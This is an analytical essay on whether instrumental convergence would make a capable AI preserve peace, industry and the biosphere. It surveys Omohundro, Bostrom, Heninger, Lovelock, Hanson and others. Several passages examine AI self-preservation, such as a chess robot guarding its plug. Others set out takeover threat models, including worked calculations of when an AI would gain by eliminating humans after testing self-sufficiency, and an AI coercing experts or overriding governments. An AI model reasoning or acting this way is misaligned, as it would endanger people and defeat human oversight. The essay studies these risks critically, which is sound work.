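# Would a capable AI value a stable society and environment as means to its goals?

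## Final goals, instrumental goals and the claim about stability

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because some things help with almost any aim. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually apply it to survival and gathering resources, and usually draw alarming conclusions. The same reasoning may also support a reassuring conclusion. An AI that needs electricity, spare parts and an intact building for its work seems to have reason to prevent wars, keep factories running and keep the climate tolerable, whatever the work is.

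A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means to something else. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of an umbrella. A person who wants to stay dry has a reason to put one up. They would not have that reason if the umbrella were full of holes or if they preferred to get wet. So an instrumental reason depends on both what the agent wants and how the world works.

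An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without valuing it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they needed one to get where they wanted to go, which doesn't imply that they enjoy buying tickets. When people in this field speak of an AI "wanting" to survive, they usually mean only that it would pursue survival as a means to its other goals.

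Much of the theory treats a capable AI as an *expected-utility maximiser*. Such an agent attaches a number, the utility U(*o*), to every outcome *o* that might come about. For each act *a* open to it, it estimates the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome. It then performs the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

The case for expecting such machines comes from economics. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Omohundro argued that an AI able to redesign itself would look for and remove such flaws, and so end up behaving like a maximiser. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments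 to the basic AI x-risk case*, however, the economic and training pressures that favour goal-directed machines may favour something looser than a maximiser. The maximiser is best treated as an idealisation, which is useful because one can calculate what it would do.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we can infer very little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence, by which he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. A being with superhuman intelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also did not claim that every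 combination would be equally easy to build.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation between intelligence and goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence comes with values. This is a good reason to doubt that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, but a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom's thesis, which is only that they are possible. Machines also need not acquire their abilities in the way that animals did. For the question of stability, the hard case is a capable AI that isn't benevolent, which orthogonality allows. If intelligence brought benevolence with it, nobody would need a further argument that a capable AI would look after the world. The more interesting claim is that an AI might do so even if it cared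 only about something unrelated, such as sand.

### The chess robot and its off switch

The modern discussion began with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that an advanced AI would have drives to model and improve its own workings, to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, and to protect that function from tampering. It would also have drives to protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

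Self-protection is the drive that matters most for the argument about stability. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) derived it from a deliberately harmless example, a robot whose utility function rewards nothing but winning as many games of chess as possible against good players.

1. The robot ranks possible futures by the number of games it wins in them.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so futures in which that happens rank very low.
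3. Some of the acts open to the robot make those futures less likely.
4. Where such an act costs few games, it raises the number of wins that the robot can expect.
5. A maximiser therefore performs it, and staying plugged in has become an instrumental goal.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot would win 10,000 games over its working life, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone unplugs it before it starts. It can then expect 9,000 wins. If guarding the plug would cut the risk to 1 per cent and take up time worth 100 games, the robot could expect 0.99 × 9,900, or 9,801 wins. It would guard the plug because doing so wins more games, not out of fear or love of life. If guarding took up time worth 1,000 games, however, the expectation would fall to 8,910, and the robot would leave the plug alone. The robot always has a reason to survive, but whether it acts on that reason depends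 on how many games it would have to give up.

The derivation does not cover every goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) set aside "perverse" cases, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which he thought irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom's version starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", which excludes an AI that cares only about the next five minutes. The derivation also does not require a particular machine to survive. A program can copy itself, and a copy that plays chess equally well serves the goal of playing good chess just as well. Bostrom suggested that, for software, continuity of the goal may matter more than continuity of any body.

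### Bostrom's list and what it leaves out

Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file their tax returns without feeling an urge to, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. He preferred the term convergent instrumental values. Attaining these values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and this must hold "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred from their usefulness that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". That inference is open to dispute, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes several later definitions that include only the claim about usefulness.

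Bostrom named five categories:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can do more for a goal that lies in the future;
- goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its final goals from change, because an agent is likelier to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and better information improve decisions about almost anything;
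- technological perfection, because more efficient methods turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent is after;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy, space and time go into nearly every project, including backup systems and defences.

He attached exceptions to these. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that needs others to trust it may deliberately change its goals so that it values keeping its promises. Another exception bears directly on stability. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rival that can set policy for the whole world, might decline to develop some technologies if it doubted that its own rule would last. A world government, for instance, might not want easily made weapons of mass destruction to exist, in case it fell apart.

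That remark is still about a ruler securing its rule. Peace, social order and a healthy physical environment are not among Omohundro's drives or Bostrom's categories, but the logic of convergence does not exclude them. Sharadin points out that philosophers used the same form of reasoning long before anyone applied it to machines, mostly to reach agreeable conclusions. The political philosopher John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which a rational person would want whatever their idea of a good life. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that we have a duty to help others because any being with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever its ends. Bostrom reasons in the same way that almost any agent has a reason to seek whatever helps with almost any goal, and this form of reasoning does not by itself determine what those things are.

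Several authors have proposed candidates close to social or environmental stability. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, observed that an agent which acts in the same world for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover and exploit them. For example, it can put the drinking glasses back in the same cupboard so that it never has to search for one. *Simplifying the environment* (2016) went further and proposed a new convergent goal of making the surroundings simpler and so more predictable, because acting in a predictable world takes less computation. The proposal included an exception for agents that benefit from disorder. A losing Go player will sometimes complicate the position in the hope that the opponent will err, and an AI that coped with disorder better than its competitors might have reason to increase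 it.

Omohundro came close to this subject in the abstract of a 2009 talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*. He described rival entities that make themselves ever more complex in order to waste one another's resources, and argued that the losses on all sides give them an incentive to set up a regime of peaceful coexistence instead. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) modelled an AI that wants only paperclips and rules over people who cannot escape it. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only some of what they make, since ruined people would produce less for it to take later. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a forum post, makes the claim most bluntly, predicting that a superhuman AI would head off nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research for the sake of its own survival.

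### The stability argument

Put together and stated in full, the argument that these authors approach from different sides has six premises.

1. The AI has a final goal that it can go on advancing over a long future.
2. It can advance that goal only while it, or a successor with the same goal, keeps operating.
3. Its operation and its work depend on outside conditions: the absence of destructive conflict, working institutions and industry, and a usable physical environment.
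4. Those conditions could fail, and the AI can make their failure less likely.
5. Preserving them serves the final goal better than any other course open to the AI, including the course of replacing them with arrangements of its own.
6. The AI recognises this and acts on it.

The conclusion is that a capable AI with almost any final goal would act to preserve peace, social order and its physical environment.

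The claim depends mostly on how a stable society compares with the AI's other options. Arbital illustrates this with another ticket example. For a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco, paying someone $20,000 for a flight is better than staying at home, but it is a bad plan if someone else sells the flight for $400. Similarly, for an AI to have an instrumental reason to keep society peaceful, peace must serve its goals better than its other options would, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital applies this test to trade and property rights and argues that they would probably fail it, because an AI able to make far more paperclips by ignoring the law than by keeping it has no instrumental reason to keep it. How often an AI would be in that position is a factual question about its power and what it still needs from others.

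"Stability" also covers four things that don't always occur together. Take an AI whose operators have set it to prove as many theorems as it can over the next century. Like the chess robot, it needs its own operation to be stable. Its computers have to keep running, and its program and goal have to come through every repair and upgrade intact. It also benefits from the absence of violent conflict, because a war could destroy the data centre, cut the power lines, or lead a government to requisition the machines for other work.

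Besides peace, the AI would need working industry. Over a hundred years its chips and cooling pumps will wear out many times, and new ones come from mines, factories and ports that depend in turn on courts, banks and engineering schools. If a peaceful country let its industry collapse, the AI could be left without replacement parts. The physical environment matters too, because floods and fires damage buildings, and heat strains both cooling and the power supply. But the AI's environmental needs overlap only partly with people's, because it needs clean air and fertile soil only as long as it depends on people who need them.

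An AI with a long task has much more reason to reduce the risk of disaster than one with a short task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a century of work to do and that each year carries a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that ends the work for good. The AI has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting the century and can expect to work for about 63 years. If it could cut the risk to 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting would rise to about 90 per cent and its expected working life to about 95 years. It could then expect to get more done even if the precautions took up a third of its time. For an AI with only a week's work to do, a 1 per cent yearly risk amounts to about one chance in five thousand, which is hardly worth reducing. The calculation is the same, however, whether the AI lowers the risk by helping governments settle their disputes or by disarming them all.

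For that reason the conclusion is easy to overstate. An AI that values peace as a means values it only so far as peace helps it prove theorems, and Bostrom warned that such cooperation lasts only while it benefits the AI. Valuing something for itself is different, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people either. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book about AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI that really does like preserving the world it came into. They think such an AI is unlikely, and they doubt that people would fare well under it. Human conservationists favour pandas over giant earwigs, and many people would gladly alter the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI's wish to preserve humanity might be just as selective, and it might try to improve us in ways we would hate.

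A stable order also need not be the present one. A world under one unchallengeable ruler could be very stable, and so could a planet of automated factories with nobody on it. An AI that wants predictability might therefore keep the society it finds or replace it with something simpler. *Simplifying the environment* points out that people have already studied the existing world at length, and that an AI that wrecked its workings would be left with a world nobody had studied. That gives the AI a reason for caution while it still relies on human knowledge, but it does not show that the present order would best serve the AI's purposes once it had learned enough to build another.

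These disagreements lead to three positions. Defenders of the stability argument hold that a capable AI would depend so heavily on human society and the natural world, or would lose so much through conflict, that it would preserve both whatever its final goals were. Proponents of the classical view hold that the same concern for survival and resources would lead a sufficiently powerful AI to seize control and remove anyone able to interfere with it. Sceptics hold that we can infer little about what an actual AI will do from a goal's usefulness, and that either prediction would require knowing much more about the AI's final goals and circumstances.

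## The case that an AI would need human industry and a living planet

Defenders of the stability argument have to show that an AI would lose something by letting society or nature collapse. The most direct way is to identify things that it needs and could not make for itself. When Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey of responses to the risks of AI, he grouped claims of this kind under the heading "They Will Need Us". These were claims that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity, as opposed to claims that it would profit from trading with us. He had so few examples that he asked the readers of a forum for more. One example was the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The heading does not appear in the published survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which warns that AIs might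 have no reason to keep humans around once humans had negligible power.

Other writers have since argued that an AI would need something it could not replace. They disagree about whether it is human industry, the climate that living things help to maintain, or the information that societies and ecosystems contain.

### Power stations, chips and the people who run them

Jeffrey Heninger argued in a post for the research group AI Impacts that an AI would need human industry. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within the same second. Heninger pointed out that an AI could defeat humanity and still lose, and argued that killing everyone in a world like the present one would be suicide for the AI.

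Heninger traces the AI's needs back through the economy. An AI runs on computers, and computers need electricity from a grid whose power stations have human staff. The grid has many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements. The computers also wear out, and Heninger estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key firms, and the steps take place in different parts of the world.

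Suppose a data centre's chips last six years and their ages range evenly from new to worn out. If deliveries stopped, a sixth of the chips would fail each year, so half would be gone after three years and all after six. An AI with a warehouse of spares would last longer. The electricity would probably fail much sooner than the chips, since many power stations need regular fuel deliveries and people to run them.

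The engineers' knowledge may be the hardest thing to replace. According to Heninger, much of the knowledge behind chipmaking exists only in their minds. They acquired it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI that had read every published paper on semiconductors would still lack this tacit knowledge, and would lose access to it if the engineers died. The AI couldn't preserve the engineers alone, because they need food, hospitals and housing, and their successors need schools. The argument therefore gives a dependent AI some reason to care about the condition of society in general.

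Heninger accepts that a capable AI might work out how to run the whole chain by itself. But it would have to try before it could be confident of this. Otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it. Most people have hands capable of any manual skill, but they still find it hard to learn a particular one.

How far this should restrain an AI depends on what else it can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal by working alongside people indefinitely, 150 if it got rid of them and kept its industry going, and none if the industry then failed. Getting rid of people would have the higher expected result only if the AI's chance of keeping the industry going were above 100/150, or two-thirds. Suppose also that this chance is 80 per cent today, and that a few years of tests would raise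 it to 99 per cent but reduce the result of success from 150 units to 145. Acting today gives an expected 120 units, while testing first gives 0.99 × 145, or about 144. The AI therefore does best by keeping people alive while it runs the tests and getting rid of them afterwards. Heninger has a good argument against killing everyone early, but it gives an AI little reason to spare people later if, as these numbers assume, the AI would gain from our absence.

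Heninger replies that people would notice if an AI ran such a test first. An AI may be able to hide its goals, but a semiconductor plant or a private electricity grid would be much harder to hide. He adds that people might request a test themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design space probes that build copies of themselves, which he calls an obviously dangerous request. This reply may be the weakest part of his defence, because companies have commercial reasons to want automated factories. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, described humanoid robots that would build more humanoid robots, and called them "the infinite money glitch". An AI that managed such factories could practise many of the skills on Heninger's list openly, with its owners' encouragement.

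An AI might also force or persuade the experts to work for it until it had learned what they know. Heninger replies that it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, across many countries, which is much harder than winning over a small group it chose. Readers of a forum copy of his post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, were less convinced. One suggested that an AI could control only the people who do the work computers need, find a much simpler way to make computing hardware, or build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn repairs. This reader doubted that people have any skill an AI could not recover if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle objects as well as people can. But the reader still expected the easiest and fastest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

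Another reader agreed that an AI that wanted power would obviously need the Earth to stay fit for humans for at least some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. This reader said Heninger had not imagined being the AI and really wanting to solve these problems, so he overstated the obstacles and missed obvious ways to reduce them. The criticism is fair, because the post lists difficulties and spends little effort on getting round them. But an AI that relied on today's power stations and chip plants would still be foolish to destroy them, and how long it would rely on them is a matter for forecasting.

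Heninger also considers an AI that doesn't mind dooming itself. He notes that his argument assumes long-term goals, and that an AI without them would have less reason to seize power in the first place. But people do sometimes commit murder-suicide, and he does not dismiss the danger. A reader of the forum copy described a related danger, an AI strong enough to do great harm but too short-sighted to see how that harm would affect it. Such an AI might seize computers, communications and power, and discover only later that nobody was left to maintain them. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this case the stability argument's sixth premise fails, because the AI does not recognise that its dependence on people gives it a reason to spare them.

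So far the argument gives an AI a reason not to attack. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* predicts that the same dependence would lead an AI to prevent nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research. The essay's AI may use almost any means to intervene, including communication, education, negotiation, deception, coercion, sabotage and hacking. It might also break privacy laws, and people might not understand why it had stopped them from doing something. An AI could therefore have a strong reason to prevent wars and still be impossible for anyone to overrule.

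The essay compares our position to that of farm animals. People who wanted meat bred cattle and chickens in large numbers instead of hunting them to extinction. One reader answered with the example of male chicks, which egg producers kill at birth because they will never lay. The reader suggested that an AI that needed people for repairs might breed them to be good with their hands and incapable of critical thought. Chickens are in no danger of dying out, so the analogy supports the claim that a dependent AI would preserve us, but not the hope that we would live well.

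### Living things and the temperature of the Earth

Heninger's supply chain gives an AI little reason to care about forests or plankton, except where the workers in that chain need them. The chemist James Lovelock thought machines would need the living world more directly. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book *Novacene*, Lovelock (2020) predicted that today's AI would give rise to "cyborgs", his term for self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials. They would design and build themselves, and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us. He expected no war between them and humanity, because they would need "the whole organic world" to keep the Earth cool.

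The prediction rests on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, explains that the hypothesis addresses why the Earth's surface has stayed habitable as the Sun has grown brighter. By Lovelock's reckoning, the Sun's output has risen by 20 per cent over the past 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the surface to 50°C and sterilised it.

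In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a computer simulation to show how life could regulate a planet without anything intending it to. Their imaginary planet, Daisyworld, circles a star that slowly grows hotter. While the planet is cool, black daisies thrive because they absorb heat, and as they spread they warm the surface. As the star grows hotter, white daisies, which reflect heat, do better, and their spread cools the planet. Competition between the two kinds of daisy keeps the temperature within bounds.

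On the real Earth, much of this regulation works through carbon dioxide. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock describes microscopic organisms near the surface of the sea whose shells contain carbon. The shells build up into chalk, which keeps their carbon out of the air. If the carbon in the world's chalk and limestone had returned to the atmosphere, he argued, the Earth would be as hot and dead as Venus. Warming can disrupt this process. When the ocean's surface is warmer than about 15°C, the warm layer floats on the denser water below, nutrients stop rising from the depths, and little can live near the surface.

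Lovelock argued that machines also have a stake in keeping the Earth cool. If the Earth's average temperature rose from about 15°C today to 47°C, water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, would drive further, irreversible warming. The planet might pass through a stage in which steam at its surface dissolved rock and "even silicon-based intelligence" would find it impossible to live there. He thought it very unlikely that the Earth would become that hot in the imaginable future, but he feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption would strike when the planet was already warm and disable the living things that cool it. On this view, a long-lived AI would have a reason to keep the biosphere healthy as insurance against such a disaster.

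Biologists including Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould criticised the Gaia hypothesis, and others complained that it gave the planet a purpose. Watson later distanced himself from the idea that any planet with life will regulate its climate. Lovelock's argument about machines requires only the weaker claim that living things have a large effect on the Earth's climate, which the London Review of Books treats as well established. Whether machines need the climate that living things maintain is a separate physical question.

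Lovelock himself claimed only that machines would need organic life "initially at least". In a 2019 BBC Science Focus interview, *James Lovelock*, he said that cyborgs would want to keep the status quo on Earth "for a fair time" and might eventually find a way to move somewhere more comfortable. He added that they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and that such projects would be "well within their capability". With enough mirrors, machines would depend much less on chalk-forming plankton.

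Even before the mirrors are in place, the argument gives cyborgs more reason to preserve plankton than people. When his interviewer asked why cyborgs would need humans, Lovelock replied that plants turn sunlight into energy and food, whereas the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But his cyborgs would be far more intelligent than we are. The London Review of Books raises this difficulty too, along with the possibility that they might keep us out of nostalgia. Lovelock imagined cyborg scientists putting live humans on display, much as Kew Gardens displays plants. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* pointed out that human activity is heating the planet now, so an AI that cared only about the temperature could cut emissions to zero at once by wiping out humanity.

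### What an AI could still learn from us

An AI with its own factories and its own means of cooling the planet might still lose information by destroying us. The argument for preserving complexity rests on the value of better predictions, which help with almost any goal. An AI improves its predictions by finding patterns, which are short descriptions of many observations, so learning is a form of compression. On this view, simulations can't teach the AI new patterns because it already has the rules that generate them, so it has to find new ones in the outside world. Most of the known universe is empty space, rock and gas, and the richest source of patterns is a planet with rainforests, languages and stock markets. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might study us in case something it learned helped it against a rival AI from another star. The AI would therefore preserve societies and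 species, because it couldn't observe them once they were gone.

The essay *AI Needs Us?* gives part of this argument a mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(*x*) = the smallest length(*p*) among all programs *p* that output *x*.

A row of a million sevens has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than a list of the results. The essay suggests that a human life resembles the coin tosses, so an AI could not capture a life completely in a smaller model.

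The essay adds that complex systems magnify small causes, citing a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. Predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside it, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. If human societies are anything like this, an AI that wanted to know what they would do next would have to preserve them and observe them.

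But this kind of complexity is a poor guide to what an AI would want to keep. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, observed that random noise may be more complex than people on information-theoretic definitions, so an AI that valued complexity for its own sake might replace us with noise. A reader of *AI Needs Us?* objected that an AI bent on learning could also compute digits of π forever and use our atoms to build the computers. Most goals require information relevant to the task. An AI that makes paperclips has no use for most details of a human life, even if they are hard to compress.

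Musk made a related claim in 2023, when he said that the "maximally curious" AI he hopes xAI will build would be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. His claim depends on xAI succeeding in making curiosity the AI's final goal, whereas the complexity argument treats curiosity as a means to almost any final goal. Fortune (2023) accepted that a maximally curious AI would probably find us interesting, but cited a short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them for entertainment.

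Musk gave Patel a better version of the argument in 2026, because this time he compared what an AI would gain by eliminating humanity with what it would lose. He said the AI would free only enough resources for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would "lose the information associated with humanity". Patel agreed that we are more interesting than rocks but doubted that we are as interesting as whatever an AI could turn us into. Musk answered that an AI trying to understand the universe would want variety as well as quantity. He also said that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that he didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk seemed not to mind much whether humans survived, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

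An AI could want to learn from humanity without wanting to leave it intact. Alexander noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. He added that researchers have occasionally raised colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run many simulations that take little compute to learn the general principles of intelligent life.

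*AI Needs Us?* anticipates this reply. It concedes that a rough model of humanity would be enough for routine purposes, but argues that a small invention or a cultural shift could make the model inaccurate, so the AI would still need real people. One reader answered that the AI would need only some real people, and only until it had calibrated its simulations against them. The reader seems right that a limited number would be enough. A pollster can learn a good deal about a country of 50 million from a few thousand people, and each further interview adds less than the one before. An AI might similarly learn most of what it could use from a modest population, a collection of genomes and a thorough archive. The paper's argument is strongest for things that nobody has yet recorded, such as an unstudied species or a craft that its practitioners have never written down, and it weakens as more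 of them are recorded.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this line of thought a common mistake. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on their book's website, they give the example of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because humans are good at simplifying things. Someone who reasons this way notices that people supply something an AI might want but never checks whether something else could supply it better.

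The argument from knowledge is also hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI would want peace and order. On that argument, an AI would value people because they are hard to predict, but an AI that wanted predictable surroundings would count that against them. A researcher who wants clean data interferes as little as possible, so an AI that treated human history as a natural experiment might let us fight our wars, as long as enough of us survived to study. It might even prefer trouble, as a reader of *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* suggested. The reader recalled Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, and thought an AI that had learned all it could from happy people might start putting others into "awful but novel" situations.

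### Dependence lasts until replacement

Each of these arguments gives an AI a reason to protect only what it cannot yet replace. The forum discussion *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes the hopeful case by analogy to bees, which people have a reason to look after because they pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. An AI might nurture us for the same reason, or because we might prove useful later. The second reason has some force even for an AI with no present use for us, because it could change its mind after keeping humanity but not after destroying it. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

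People once depended on horses as they now depend on bees. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who notes that Britain's horse population peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, when horses ploughed fields, hauled wagons and carried armies. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had replaced so many that fewer than two million remained. A substitute can displace the original without matching it in every respect. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to chess, where a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone.

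An AI could replace human industry and natural systems at different times. It might automate its mines and chip plants while it still relied on forests and plankton to cool the planet. It would then have a reason to protect the biosphere but much less reason to protect the people in it. It also wouldn't have to wait for someone else to supply the replacements. An AI that depends on human industry could lose everything in a war it failed to prevent, so the concern for survival that leads it to protect our factories also gives it a reason to build its own.

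## The case that cooperation and law serve almost any goal

An AI that built its own factories would no longer depend on human industry, but it would still share the world with people, governments and probably other AIs, which could help or hinder it. Some writers therefore argue that social order is a convergent instrumental goal. They think almost any agent gets more of what it wants in a world where others give help, keep agreements and respect property.

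### Mutual need and the villagers' pitchforks

In 1785 Kant imagined a prosperous man who wishes nobody harm but sees no reason to help anyone. Sharadin describes a common reading on which Kant replied that the man's powers are limited too, so he has reason to prefer a world in which people help one another.

An agent can want a cooperative world without doing its share to maintain it. Someone who could count on help however he behaved would gain most by accepting it and giving none. Kant ruled this out with a moral principle, that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow. An expected-utility maximiser has no such principle unless someone builds it in, so anyone arguing that an AI would cooperate has to show that refusing would hinder the AI's own goals.

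The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, restated the argument in reply to Omohundro's warning that AIs would behave like sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. He wrote that any intelligence with enough foresight would realise that ignoring the interests of others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

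Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, took Waser to mean that societies without some form of ethical cooperation are unlikely to survive, and that new societies tend to develop one as they grow. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. If ethics is an attractor, a society that almost has it would go on to acquire it, but a society that started elsewhere might settle into a different attractor, so the claim doesn't imply that every society must end up ethical.

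Goertzel thought the argument held only among agents of roughly equal ability. Oppressed people can revolt, he argued, because they are about as capable as their oppressors. If one group were far more capable by nature, he expected its members to behave ethically towards one another and exploit everyone else. Waser answered in the comments that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Haiti, where a revolt ended slavery, counts against this claim. Goertzel's reply was a stronger objection. He said slaves were never much less capable than their owners, so we can't infer from the history of slavery what would happen between groups that really differed in ability.

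Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised a similar objection in 2010, asking what would restrain an AI so powerful that people could not threaten it. Waser answered in 2014 that many different minds solve problems better than one immense mind, so even an AI with nothing to fear would eventually become sociable. But he conceded that a poorly designed AI "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He wanted designers to give AIs moral emotions that they could not alter, including an aversion to being without equals. Cooperation based on such emotions would result from the AI's design, whereas the stability argument needs cooperation to follow from almost any goal.

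Josh Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, was more optimistic, predicting in *Ethics for Machines* that within about fifty years AIs would be the only really moral creatures and people would learn their morals from them. He expected evolution to favour self-interested machines, but thought a self-interested AI might want to be moral for its own good. His evidence was the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which small computer programs played repeated rounds of a game against one another, choosing each time to cooperate or cheat. Cheating a cooperative partner scored highest in a single round, but programs that cooperated first and retaliated against cheats did better over the whole tournament.

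In one common version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two programs that cooperate get 3 points each, a program that cheats a cooperator gets 5, and two that cheat each other get 1 each. A program that cheats a partner who will never trust it again gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating lowers its total score if the two meet often enough. This result depends heavily on the rules, which don't let a program destroy its partner or take the partner's future points. People worry that a powerful AI could do these things.

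Hall also argued in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that people have become morally better as they have become smarter, and that AIs would follow the same path to a "hyperhuman morality". He was predicting what AIs would come to value for its own sake. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis matters less in practice, but his prediction doesn't give an AI that stays indifferent to us an instrumental reason to cooperate.

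### What trade is worth to the stronger side

People may still have something to sell to an AI that is better than they are at everything. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, gives the example of a person who uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

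Both sides gain, but the person may not earn enough to live on. The AI would never give more than four hamburgers for a video, because making four hamburgers takes it 20 joules, and it could make the video itself with 20 joules. If the person's food and rent come to more than four hamburgers for each video they make, they will run out of money however hard they work. If a newer AI could make a video with 10 joules, it would give at most two hamburgers. Similarly, Britain's horses could still pull carts in 1924, but much of that work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

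The argument from comparative advantage is also only a comparison between trading and leaving one another alone, and a powerful AI might be able to take what the person owns. In this example, trading saves the AI 10 joules, while seizing the 10,000 joules that the person would have spent on one video would let it make 500 videos. So trade protects the person only if something else makes theft a bad idea.

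### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that law could make theft a bad idea for an AI. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compared choosing which robots to live among to choosing a country to move to. Emigrants would look for a place where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or belongings, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson argued that as long as robots and people have similar abilities, we should want robots that are capable and law-abiding, because they would make good trading partners.

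Once robots are vastly more capable than us, we would be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. We would have few skills to offer and live on what we already owned, so we would depend on the robots to respect our property. Hanson thought we could expect a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* also recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances of shared interest would include both.

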